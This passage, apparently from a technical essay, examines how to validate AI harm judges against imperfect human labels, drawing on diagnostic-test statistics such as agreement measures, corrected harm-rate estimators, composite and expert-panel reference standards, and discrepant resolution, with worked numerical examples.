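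A reference standard doesn't have to be perfect. The FDA lets professional opinion and practice determine the best available method, and it allows the target to be any condition that should prompt a particular action. A developer could therefore argue that trained review is the reference standard for "outputs we should block", and report sensitivity and specificity. However, the FDA wants manufacturers to consult it first if the standard is known to be wrong for a non-negligible share of patients.

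The guidance warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. In its main example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about seven of those 211. The older test misses 11 of the 51 patients who have the condition, and the new test misses six of those 11. Positive percent agreement is 91%, although the new test's sensitivity is 86%. If the example had four times as many healthy patients, positive percent agreement would drop to 77% with no change in either test.

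Agreement can also understate how good a test is. A new test that is better than the old one will often disagree with it, and the FDA states that no statistical method can distinguish this situation from one in which the new test is worse. Leaving out difficult cases, by contrast, makes a test look better than it is, so the mental-health validation that dropped every item with a neutral expert verdict probably overstated its judge's agreement.

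### Comparing the judge with each annotator

A researcher can't tell from percent agreement alone how much agreement is enough. If trained reviewers match each other on only 85% of outputs, it would be unreasonable to expect 95% from a judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes that a judge can replace human annotators if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

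Suppose annotators A, B and C label the same 100 outputs. The researcher sets A aside and scores both the judge and A on each output by the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. If B, C and the judge all marked an output harmful and A did not, the judge scores 1 and A scores 0. If B and C disagree, the judge and A both score one half, whichever label they chose.

The researcher then calculates how often the judge scores at least as high as A, and vice versa. Ties count for both. If the judge scores higher on five outputs, A scores higher on seven and they tie on 88, the judge gets 93% and A gets 95%.

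Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test allows it to be slightly worse, by a margin ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's figure is significantly above A's figure minus ε. Here the judge trails A by two points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it passes the comparison with A at a margin of ten points (p is about 0.01).

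The researcher repeats the comparison with B set aside and then with C, and adjusts the p-values because the three tests are related. The judge passes overall if it wins against at least half of the annotators. It can win while doing slightly worse than an annotator, as it did against A in this example. With expert annotators and enough outputs, a judge could trail each annotator by more than ten points and still pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring wins against more than half of the annotators when the stakes are high.

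Omar and colleagues adapted the test for datasets in which different people label different items. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the judge's label, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and the mixed panel. They repeat this on many resampled datasets and pass the judge if the mixed panel's disagreement is reliably less than 10% higher than the human panel's. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 95 of 201 combinations when each used its best prompting method.

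One of those datasets, a collection of images, has known correct labels. The average annotator was right about 94% of the images. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that agreement with people can identify accurate judges, at least for tasks that most people do well, such as naming the object in a picture.

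Safety labels are a harder case. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the human panel's alpha was 0.20. With the default prompt, replacing one human label with a model's label lowered agreement for ten of the eleven models. The default margin also becomes more lenient as human agreement falls. At an alpha of 0.20, disagreement is 0.80, so the margin is 0.08, which allows alpha to fall to 0.12, a loss of 40%. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass once human agreement drops below 0.1.

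Rare harm causes a separate problem for the original test. Suppose three annotators with the error rates from the last section (Se_H = 0.90, Sp_H = 0.99) err independently on 1,000 outputs, of which five are truly harmful. Each annotator will be the only one to flag about ten outputs, nearly all by mistake, while all three will flag about four. A judge that never flags anything scores higher than each annotator on about ten outputs, lower on about four, and the same on the rest, so it passes easily without detecting any harm.

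Anyone validating a harm judge on ordinary traffic would need the modified test that Calderon and colleagues provide for imbalanced labels. The version by Omar and colleagues would reject this judge, given enough data, because it uses alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Replacing one human label with a constant "not harmful" would cut alpha from 0.28 to 0.14, about twice the drop the margin allows.

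A judge gains nothing on either test by noticing something that all the annotators missed. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge gets the best possible score by repeating the annotators' majority vote. If all three annotators overlook a piece of coded slang, a judge that recognizes it loses to each of them on that output. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that bias shared by humans and model limits every test that relies on human annotations. Even when they simulated such a bias, judges less accurate than the humans passed less than 5% of the time, but that rate depends on how strong the shared bias is.

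### What corrected harm rates estimate

Several methods correct a judge's verdicts using a small calibration sample that has human labels. Each flag falls either on an output that humans would mark harmful ("human yes") or on one that they wouldn't ("human no"), so:

P(flag) = P(flag | human yes)·r + P(flag | human no)·(1 − r)

Solving for r gives:

r = [P(flag) − P(flag | human no)] / [P(flag | human yes) − P(flag | human no)]

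The judge's verdicts on all the outputs give P(flag), and the calibration sample gives the two conditional rates, which are the judge's positive percent agreement and one minus its negative percent agreement. If the calibration items are a random sample of the traffic, these rates are the same in the sample and the traffic, apart from sampling error, and the formula recovers r. The true label doesn't appear in the equation, so this holds however often the humans are wrong and whether or not the judge shares their mistakes.

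Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to AI judges. The paper defines a correct response as one that humans judge to be correct. By that definition r is the truth, so no further correction is needed.

Prediction-powered methods also estimate r. They take the judge's flag rate on all outputs and subtract the average difference between judge and human labels in the calibration sample. In a random sample, that difference averages P(flag) − r, so subtracting it leaves r. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) state in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that they are estimating the average human label. They show that the prediction-powered approach is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula in large samples, unless the judge is perfect.

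The difference can be large when the judge is poor. Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on votes by people who had compared two chatbots' answers, using 10% of the votes for calibration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% confidence intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with a tuned prediction-powered method and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan and Gladen's formula.

Calibration items can also have unequal chances of selection, as long as the researcher knows those chances. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, send outputs to human labelers more often when the human label is hard to predict, then weight each label to correct for the unequal selection. The method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy. On chatbot comparisons, it needed about 870 human labels to reach the same precision as the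 best alternative did with about 1,100. It again estimates the average human label, so it can't show whether the labels are right.

### The rare-harm example

Take the last section's rarest case again, in which 500 of 100,000 outputs are truly harmful and the humans also mark 995 harmless ones as harmful. With θ at 0.5%:

r = θ·Se_H + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp_H) = 0.0045 + 0.00995 = 0.01445

The human-labeled harm rate is therefore about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. The judge (Se_J = 0.90, Sp_J = 0.98) flags 450 harmful outputs and 1,990 harmless ones, or 2.44% of the traffic. The table shows the corrected estimate for this flag rate with each of three calibration samples. Human and judge errors are independent throughout.

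| | Perfect labels | Human labels, random sample of traffic | Human labels, half-harmful sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(flag \| labeled harmful) | 0.900 | 0.294 | 0.890 |
| P(flag \| labeled harmless) | 0.020 | 0.0204 | 0.101 |
| P(flag) on the traffic | 0.0244 | 0.0244 | 0.0244 |
| Corrected harm rate | 0.5% | 1.4% | −9.7% |

With perfect labels, the calculation is (0.0244 − 0.020)/(0.900 − 0.020), which gives the true rate of 0.5%. With human labels on a random sample of the traffic, it is (0.02440 − 0.02045)/(0.29405 − 0.02045), which gives 1.4%. The correction has removed the judge's errors relative to the humans, as designed, but left the humans' own errors in place.

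According to the FDA guidance, increasing the number of subjects does nothing to reduce bias, and the same is true of labeling more outputs. If people labeled 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, their estimate of r would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. With 100,000 outputs, the margin would shrink to 0.07 points, and the confidence interval would run from roughly 1.4% to 1.5%. The researcher would be more confident in an estimate that is still almost three times θ.

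When harm is rare, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only about five harmful ones, which is a reason to calibrate on a half-harmful sample instead. But applying the rates from the last section's half-harmful sample to the traffic gives an estimated harm rate of (0.0244 − 0.1007)/(0.8903 − 0.1007), or about −10%.

The judge behaves the same on this sample as on real traffic, but its apparent false-alarm rate on the sample is 10% because harmful outputs that it caught and the humans missed count as false alarms. On real traffic, harmful outputs make up only 50 of the 98,555 outputs that humans would mark harmless, so the apparent false-alarm rate is 2%. The correction uses the sample's rate, so it subtracts far more false alarms than the judge produces on real traffic, and the estimate falls below zero.

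*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that its corrected estimate stays unbiased when the calibration sample and the test data have different proportions of correct responses, provided that the judge's error rates given the true label are the same in both. This holds when the labels are perfect, as in the first column of the table, where a half-harmful sample would also give rates of 0.900 and 0.020. But when labels contain errors, the judge's flag rate given the human label changes with the proportion of harmful items, even if its flag rate given the true label is constant.

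The paper also replaces any negative value in its confidence interval with zero. With 10,000 calibration items, the interval in this example would run from about −11% to −9%, which the replacement would turn into 0% to 0%. A developer who used this interval would report no harm, with apparent certainty, for a model that produces 500 harmful outputs in every 100,000.

The prediction-powered correction also fails, but by less. In the half-harmful sample, the judge flags 46.0% of outputs and the humans mark 45.5% harmful. Subtracting the difference of 0.5 percentage points from 2.44% gives 1.9%, which is neither r nor θ. Weighting, as in the method by Gao and colleagues, would recover r if the researcher had drawn the sample from the traffic with known probabilities, but a half-harmful set assembled from test prompts has no such probabilities.

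Reusing one calibration sample for several models can also distort a comparison between them enough to make the better one look reliably worse (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions with known answers, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's.

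In Fiedler's study, the judge was in fact less accurate on one model's answers. Label errors can make a judge's accuracy seem to drop in the same way when it is constant. The harm judge in the example has a true J of 0.88 in both the half-harmful sample and the traffic, but measured against human labels, its J is 0.79 in the sample and 0.27 on the traffic. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing calibration data, which would show the mismatch but not its cause.

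### When the human-labeled rate is the right target

A defender of the human standard can reply that 1.4% is the right answer. If the policy means what the reviewers decide, the 995 extra outputs are violations too, and 0.5% measures something else. This position is reasonable when the developer wants to measure policy compliance, for example to forecast how many outputs its reviewers would remove or to check that an automated filter follows their decisions. For a ban on "offensive language", whether a quotation counts may depend only on how the reviewers interpret the rule. Even then, r is a single number only for a specified labeling process, and Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often allow several valid interpretations.

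The human-labeled rate is also more useful for comparing models than for measuring one. If the labelers have the same error rates on both models' outputs, the difference between the two values of r is (Se_H + Sp_H − 1) times the true difference, or 89% of it in this example. The false alarms largely cancel out, and the safer model still has the lower rate. However, r understates relative improvements. If a developer cut the true harm rate in half, from 0.5% to 0.25%, r would fall only from 1.4% to 1.2%, which would look like a 15% improvement.

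The case for r is weaker when the reviewers wouldn't stand by their own labels. Some of the 995 false labels may be slips that a reviewer would correct on a second reading. The policy means what trained reviewers would decide when they apply it properly, and a reviewer who misreads an output hasn't applied it properly. In the ICML audit from the first section, for example, the authors checked some of the hired labelers' labels and disagreed with 5% of them. A rate calculated from single, unchecked labels can therefore be wrong even if human judgment is the standard.

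Other labels depend on facts independent of the reviewers' opinions, such as whether instructions for making a weapon would work, and even a unanimous panel can be wrong about those. For these labels, r measures how dangerous the outputs look to the panel. A developer who wants to know how dangerous the outputs actually are needs θ.

Taking the human label as the standard directly affects decisions that depend on a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, while limiting the chance of certifying a model that fails too often. The test treats human labels as the truth and uses them to estimate the judge's error rates. It then calculates how often the judge would flag outputs from a model exactly at the limit, and certifies the tested model if its outputs are flagged less often than that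 by more than sampling error could explain.

Suppose the limit is 1%. With perfect labels, the calculated flag rate for a model at the limit is 0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or 2.88%. The model in the example has a flag rate of 2.44%, so with enough data it would pass, as it should with a true harm rate of 0.5%. With human labels on a random sample of traffic, the calculated flag rate at the limit is only 2.32%, so the model would fail.

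That mistake keeps a safe model off the market, but label errors can also let an unsafe model through. If reviewers flagged no harmless outputs but missed 40% of harmful ones, a model with a true harm rate of 1.5% would have an r of 0.9%. Feng and colleagues' guarantee would then apply to the 0.9%, and with enough data the test would certify the model.

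## Building a better reference label

When a label depends on facts, such as whether instructions for making a weapon would work, the natural response to label errors is to improve the labels. Researchers can collect several labels per output and combine them by a fixed rule, or bring in experts to discuss the hard cases. They then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity as usual, using the improved label as the reference.

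The labelers should settle the reference label before anyone sees the judge's verdicts. Pavlou and colleagues explain that in radiology, a positive result on the new test may lead readers to search the reference scan more carefully for disease. Similarly, a labeler who knows that the judge flagged an output may reread it until something looks harmful. Re-checking only the outputs on which judge and human disagree also lets the verdicts influence the reference, because they determine which labels are re-checked.

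### Majority vote

The simplest improvement is to have three people label each item and use the label that at least two chose. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, checked GPT-4o's labels this way. Thirty-five annotators labeled 20 random samples each, and the majority label served as the reference. GPT-4o's harm-severity labels matched the reference 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90.

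Suppose each of three labelers is wrong about 10% of outputs and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

Now suppose that half of each labeler's errors fall on outputs that mislead all three. These outputs make up 5% of the sample, and the majority gets every one of them wrong. On the other 95%, each labeler errs with probability 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, so the majority errs on 3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³, or about 0.8%. The overall error rate is:

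0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%

Each labeler is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority vote now removes less than half of the errors instead of almost three quarters. Adding more labelers barely helps. With five, the majority's error rate is 5.1%, compared with 0.9% if all errors were independent, and no number of labelers can bring it below 5%.

Labelers can make the same errors because they lack the same knowledge or hold similar views. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful social media posts about US elections, found that crowd workers' demographics measurably affected how they applied its five content labels. If most available workers lean the same way, a majority vote will usually preserve that lean. A vote also gives every labeler equal weight, unlike statistical models that estimate each labeler's reliability.

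### Composite rules

A composite reference is a label computed by a fixed rule from several imperfect labels. With two labelers, the researcher can count an output as harmful if either of them marks it harmful, or only if both do. Under the "either" rule, a harmful output gets the wrong label only if both labelers miss it, and a harmless output gets the right label only if both labelers are right. If their errors are independent:

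Se_either = 1 − (1 − Se_1)(1 − Se_2)

Sp_either = Sp_1·Sp_2

The "both" rule reverses this:

Se_both = Se_1·Se_2

Sp_both = 1 − (1 − Sp_1)(1 − Sp_2)

For two labelers who each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the "either" rule gives a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.98, and the "both" rule gives 0.81 and 0.9999. The next table uses these combined labels to evaluate the judge from the earlier examples, which has a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a true specificity of 0.98. It shows the judge's apparent sensitivity when 0.5% of outputs are harmful and its apparent specificity when half are, because single labels distorted these two values most.

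| Reference label | Se_H | Sp_H | Apparent Se_J, 0.5% harmful | Apparent Sp_J, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Either of two | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Both of two | 0.81 | 0.9999 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Majority of three | 0.97 | 0.9997 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The "both" rule suits rare harms. Among 100,000 outputs of which 500 are harmful, the "either" rule correctly labels 495 of the harmful ones but also mislabels 1,980 harmless ones. The "both" rule correctly labels only 405 of the harmful outputs, but it mislabels only about ten harmless ones, so nearly all of its "harmful" labels are correct. The 95 harmful outputs it misses hardly affect the judge's apparent specificity, because they are mixed with more than 99,000 harmless ones. The "both" rule is a poor choice when half the sample is harmful, because it mislabels 19% of the harmful outputs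 as harmless, and the judge's correct flags on those count as false alarms.

The "both" rule also adds little labeling work when harm is rare, because the second labeler needs to see only the outputs that the first marked harmful, which in this example are 1,445 of 100,000. Medical researchers call this serial or conditional testing. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) note in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that its main weakness is that the second test can't recover a case that the first one missed.

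The "either" rule makes more sense for finding harmful outputs than for measuring a judge, for example when a developer wants to collect every possible violation for closer review. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in a model of two tests for latent tuberculosis. Requiring two positive results led to less treatment and lower costs than using one test, while accepting either positive result led to more treatment and higher costs.

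Independence matters as much for these rules as for a majority vote. As Fanshawe and colleagues explain, the "both" rule loses specificity when two tests tend to give false positives for the same healthy patients. If the labelers in the rare-harm example shared half of their false positives, perhaps on chemistry answers that look dangerous but don't work, the rule would mislabel 500 harmless outputs instead of ten. The judge's apparent sensitivity would drop from 0.88 to 0.41.

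The result can also be too high. The judge misses 50 of the 500 harmful outputs, and all 50 could be among the 95 that the "both" rule discards. The judge's apparent sensitivity would then be 0.98.

*Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) analyzes the "either" rule algebraically, with chlamydia testing as the motivating example. Each added test raises the composite's sensitivity and lowers its specificity unless every test has perfect specificity. With five labelers like those above, the "either" rule would find nearly all 500 harmful outputs but would also mislabel almost 4,900 harmless ones. The paper concludes that such a composite is only guaranteed to beat a single imperfect test if its components never produce false positives and its errors are independent of those of the new test being evaluated.

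*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) adds that estimates based on a composite vary with prevalence, so they may not be comparable between studies.

### The typhoid example

Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give a numerical example of how a composite reference can replace one error with another. In their example, 20% of patients have typhoid, and a new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. The usual reference is a blood culture, which detects half of the cases but never gives a false positive.

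If the two tests' errors are independent, comparing the new test with the culture gives the correct sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82%. Storey and colleagues then assume that the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4 among those who have typhoid. In that scenario, the new test detects 96% of the cases the culture detects and only 64% of those it misses. Because only culture-positive patients are counted as cases, the new test's apparent sensitivity rises to 96%.

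Their composite counts a patient as having typhoid if the patient has a fever and tests positive on either the culture or a second test with 85% sensitivity and specificity. This composite detects 74% of cases, up from the culture's 50%, but its specificity is only 88%. Because patients without typhoid outnumber those with it by four to one, 39% of the patients the composite counts as positive don't have typhoid. The new test is correctly negative for most of them, and each of those results counts as a miss. With the same shared errors as before, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 53.2% and its apparent specificity is 85.4%. The composite therefore underestimates the new test's sensitivity by 27 points, whereas the culture alone overestimated it by 16.

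In one version of the example, the new test's errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the second test's, and the composite gives a sensitivity of 75.4% and a specificity of 92.6%, both within five points of the true values. But this happens because the shared errors raise the apparent sensitivity by about as much as the composite's false positives lower it. Researchers in a real study wouldn't know how strong the correlation was, so they couldn't tell whether the two biases had canceled out.

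Storey and colleagues also found that a composite may be unnecessary when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 5%, the culture alone gives nearly correct values if errors are independent, even though it misses half the cases. This agrees with the result for the "both" rule, which also misses many cases but raises very few false alarms.

They still recommend a composite for typhoid, mainly so that studies can be compared. They found 21 studies that used one, and no two used the same rule. A composite is also transparent and easy to calculate, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than the test it evaluates. Xie and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of a urine test for a common cause of pneumonia. A statistical model in that review estimated that the urine test was more sensitive than the composite of cultures used as its reference.

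Any rule for setting the reference label should leave out the method under evaluation. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that this avoids incorporation bias, which occurs when a test's own result helps determine the reference. If a harm judge's verdict counted as one of three votes, the judge would agree with the majority whenever the two humans disagreed.

### Expert panels and adjudication

A fixed rule for combining labels ignores the labelers' reasons. If one chemist has noticed that a procedure omits a necessary catalyst and two others haven't, a majority vote produces the wrong label, while a discussion would probably produce the right one. Medical researchers often use expert panels for this reason.

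*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured how much discussion changed the labels for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discussed the ones they disagreed about until they reached a consensus. The final grades included 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. Individually, the specialists had missed 18% to 26% of these cases, and their majority vote had missed 11.9% (25 cases).

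The specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed. If all three gave a photograph the same wrong grade, neither the majority vote nor the discussion could correct the error, and the 11.9% doesn't include it.

The change in labels also changed the measured performance of an AI system. Krause and colleagues compared three versions of their model using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

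| Reference grade | Original model | Original model, larger images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The first two versions scored higher against the majority vote than against the consensus, but the final version scored the same against both. When Krause and colleagues gave the model larger images, its AUC for mild or worse disease rose by less than one percentage point against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. A developer with only majority grades would have had little reason to use larger images.

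This is probably because larger images reveal small signs of disease that the graders often missed. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, may fill one pixel or less in the small images but about seven in the large ones. When Krause and colleagues checked the majority grades of three general ophthalmologists against the consensus, missed microaneurysms were the most common error, at 36%. If the reference misses them too, a model that detects them seems to raise false alarms.

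However, the consensus isn't a neutral standard for judging the final model, because Krause and colleagues had used other consensus grades from the same kind of panel to tune it. The model may have partly learned the panel's conventions.

### How to run a panel

Researchers have little evidence about which kind of panel works best. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies. Where the studies gave the details, 51 panels decided together and 17 combined individual assessments. Almost half had two members. Bertens and colleagues consider panels of three or fewer small, because researchers use panels when a diagnosis is difficult.

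Discussion lets one member correct the others, but it also lets a senior or persistent member win an argument while wrong. To prevent this, *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* had three physicians label each patient without seeing each other's answers, and took the majority label. Krause and colleagues combined the two approaches by collecting independent grades before discussing the disagreements. This order also preserves the original grades, so researchers can report how often the experts disagreed before they talked.

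A panel needs a rule for disagreements that discussion doesn't resolve. Only 29 of the 81 studies described how they handled disagreements, and one counted the disease as absent. Bertens and colleagues advise an odd number of members if the panel votes. An even number allows ties, as with the ten annotators per item in *BabelSafe*. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting large language models, recommends sending deadlocks to a neutral expert so that the label doesn't go to "whoever argues longer." It also recommends a trial round of mostly edge cases, so that the experts find gaps in the guidelines before the main labeling.

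Panelists usually shouldn't see the result of the test under evaluation, because they may give it too much weight. Bertens and colleagues note that withholding it can also cause errors if it contains useful information. Two of the studies they reviewed handled this by having the panel decide twice, once without the result and once with it.

A harm judge's explanation might give experts information that the output doesn't, such as the meaning of a slang term, but its verdict alone does not. A panel could settle its labels first, then read the explanations for all outputs and record any changes separately. The researcher could report the judge's accuracy against both sets of labels, with the first as the main result.

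Few studies describe their panels well enough for others to repeat their methods. Bertens and colleagues found that 67 of the 81 studies they reviewed left out key information about who was on the panel, what they saw or how they decided. *The LEADING guideline* sets out reporting standards for such panels in medicine.

### Expert labels and crowd labels

Experts cost more than crowd workers, and their labels can differ greatly from the crowd's. *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) compared labels from experts, crowd workers and GPT-4-Turbo, which each classified 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. The experts were ten communication students with extensive training in the study's definition of harm, and usually only one of them labeled each video. The crowd label was the majority vote of three workers, and the GPT-4-Turbo label was the majority result of three runs. The experts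 marked 78% of the videos harmful, the crowd 65% and GPT-4-Turbo 54%.

With the expert labels as the standard, GPT-4-Turbo had an AUC of 0.70 and the crowd only 0.52. For a yes-or-no label, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the crowd's majority label was barely better than chance at predicting the expert label. Krippendorff's alpha among the crowd workers was 0.21. Taking the majority vote didn't bring the crowd close to the experts, though Jo and Wojcieszak expected it to reduce the effect of individual variation.

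This doesn't prove that the crowd was usually wrong. The study's definition of harm included video game footage (as potentially addictive) and clickbait titles, which an untrained person may not consider harmful even after reading the categories. The median crowd worker also spent only about 18 minutes on 25 videos, or 44 seconds each. So the gap reflects differences in training and effort as well as knowledge. The experts didn't always agree with each other either, and on hate and harassment they agreed only 59% of the time.

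Sometimes a reference label should reflect the opinions of people without specialist training. For *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, annotators judged whether a response was acceptable from a parent's perspective, without reference to a formal policy. A child-safety practitioner calibrated the severity of grooming and predation risks, because judging those requires specialist knowledge. The annotators agreed on 78% of a set of responses, with a kappa of 0.53. More expertise might not have raised agreement, because parents may disagree about what is acceptable.

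### Whether better labels are worth the cost

A validation sample can be much smaller than a training set, which helps because few developers may be able to afford several labels per output, let alone expert reviews as long as those for *SciHazard*. Krause and colleagues used consensus grades for tuning on a set only 0.22% as large as their training data, and for validation on fewer than 2,000 photographs.

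Collecting more labels on fewer outputs can also be a better use of the same budget. Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 labels on a sample in which half the outputs are harmful, and the labelers have the usual error rates and err independently. If one person labels each of 3,000 outputs, the judge's apparent specificity is 0.90, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The developer could instead have two people label each output and add a third only when they disagree. This gives the same labels as a majority vote of three people on every output but takes only 2.1 labels per output, so the budget covers about 1,430 outputs. Apparent specificity is then 0.96, much closer to the true 0.98, and the margin of error is still about 1.5 points because the more consistent labels make up for the smaller sample.

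AI models can reduce the cost further, but they bring back the problem of shared errors. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety judges, used three AI models to produce the initial labels. Three safety experts then independently checked only samples from each level of agreement among the models. Where no expert checked the label, a judge that makes the same mistake as the models will be marked correct.

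### What a consensus can hide

Another objection is that a single final label hides the doubt behind it. Jafari and colleagues argue that when psychiatrists disagree because they follow different clinical approaches, averaging their ratings produces a compromise that may match none of their views. Larger panels don't solve this, because the differences are consistent and don't cancel out. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve the disagreement.

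Labels that hide a panel's doubt can also bias the judge's measured accuracy. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, used simulations to study expert panels that had to choose "present" or "absent" even when uncertain. Suppose a panel believes that each of 100 outputs has a 70% chance of being harmful, and that its estimates are accurate. If it labels all 100 harmful, about 30 labels will be wrong. A perfect judge would pass those 30 outputs and appear to have missed 30 harmful ones.

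A panel can avoid some of this by recording how sure it is. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* used an "indeterminate" label when the experts reached no majority or when most of them were unsure. Bertens and colleagues suggest using recorded certainty to test how robust the results are, for instance by giving uncertain cases less weight. Researchers should still report how the judge performed on the uncertain outputs.

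These measures work best when the doubt comes from missing information. If the experts disagree about the rule itself, they may reach agreement by writing a more precise rule. The retina specialists found gray areas in the official grading definitions and resolved many of their disagreements by refining those definitions. Another panel might have refined them differently, and Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different panels as a next step. For a response about suicide, the consensus could depend on whether the psychiatrist who led the panel put safety or engagement first.

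## Why re-checking only the disagreements misleads

Expert review of every output costs too much, so researchers have to choose which labels to re-check. The outputs on which the judge and the human labeler disagree seem the obvious choice, because there are usually few of them and, if each output has one correct label, at least one of the two must be wrong each time.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. It has three steps:

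1. Compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels on the whole sample.
2. Have a third party, the resolver, label only the outputs on which they disagree.
3. Replace the human labels on those outputs with the resolver's, then recalculate sensitivity and specificity.

In the half-harmful sample of 10,000 outputs from earlier sections, the judge and the humans disagree on 1,048 outputs if their errors are independent. A resolver who is always right would find that the humans mislabeled 499 of these. Reviewing about a tenth of the sample would therefore correct 91% of the humans' 550 mistakes. The judge's apparent specificity would rise from 0.90 to its true value of 0.98. Its apparent sensitivity would go from 0.89 to 0.91, about as close to the true 0.90 as before.

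Re-checking only the disagreements works much less well when the judge and the humans make the same errors. If both miss 300 harmful outputs instead of 50, the same perfect resolver corrects only 249 of the 550 mistakes. The judge's apparent sensitivity was already too high, and the review raises it further.

| | True value | Human labels | Perfect resolver | Coin flip as resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
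| Sensitivity, independent errors | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Specificity, independent errors | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity, shared misses | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.97 |
| Specificity, shared misses | 0.98 | 0.945 | 0.981 | 0.97 |

If reviewers correct every wrong label among the disagreements, the only wrong labels left are those where the judge made the same mistake as the human, and these are all scored as correct answers by the judge. The revised sensitivity and specificity are therefore upper limits on the judge's true values in the sample, and reviewers can't tell from the disagreements alone how much lower the true values are.

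### Why the results almost always improve

Step 3 can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse. The judge gains a correct verdict whenever the resolver sides with it, and the table otherwise stays the same. The FDA guidance points out that even resolving disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In the half-harmful sample with independent errors, doing so would raise the judge's apparent sensitivity from 0.89 to 0.95.

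Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, write the revised label as a formula. In the terms used here, J, H and R are the labels from the judge, the human and the resolver, with 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "not harmful":

revised label = J·H + J·(1 − H)·R + (1 − J)·H·R

Re-checking only the disagreements amounts to a majority vote among the judge, the human and the resolver. When the judge and the human agree, they outvote the resolver, and when they disagree, the resolver has the deciding vote. The judge therefore helps set the label that researchers score it against, which is the incorporation bias described in the last section. Even if all three make independent errors, the judge's errors are correlated with those of the revised label.

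Subtil and colleagues included the method in their comparison despite heavy criticism of it, and were surprised to find that it was the best choice in some scenarios. The first two rows of the table show one such case. However, a researcher would need to know that the errors were independent before relying on the result, and re-checking the disagreements doesn't test that.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

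Much of the argument about discrepant resolution concerned chlamydia. In the 1990s, laboratories evaluating new tests for the bacterium's DNA often used cell culture as the reference, but culture misses many infections. When a DNA test was positive and the culture negative, the DNA test might well be right, so researchers re-tested those specimens and reclassified the patients whose infections they confirmed.

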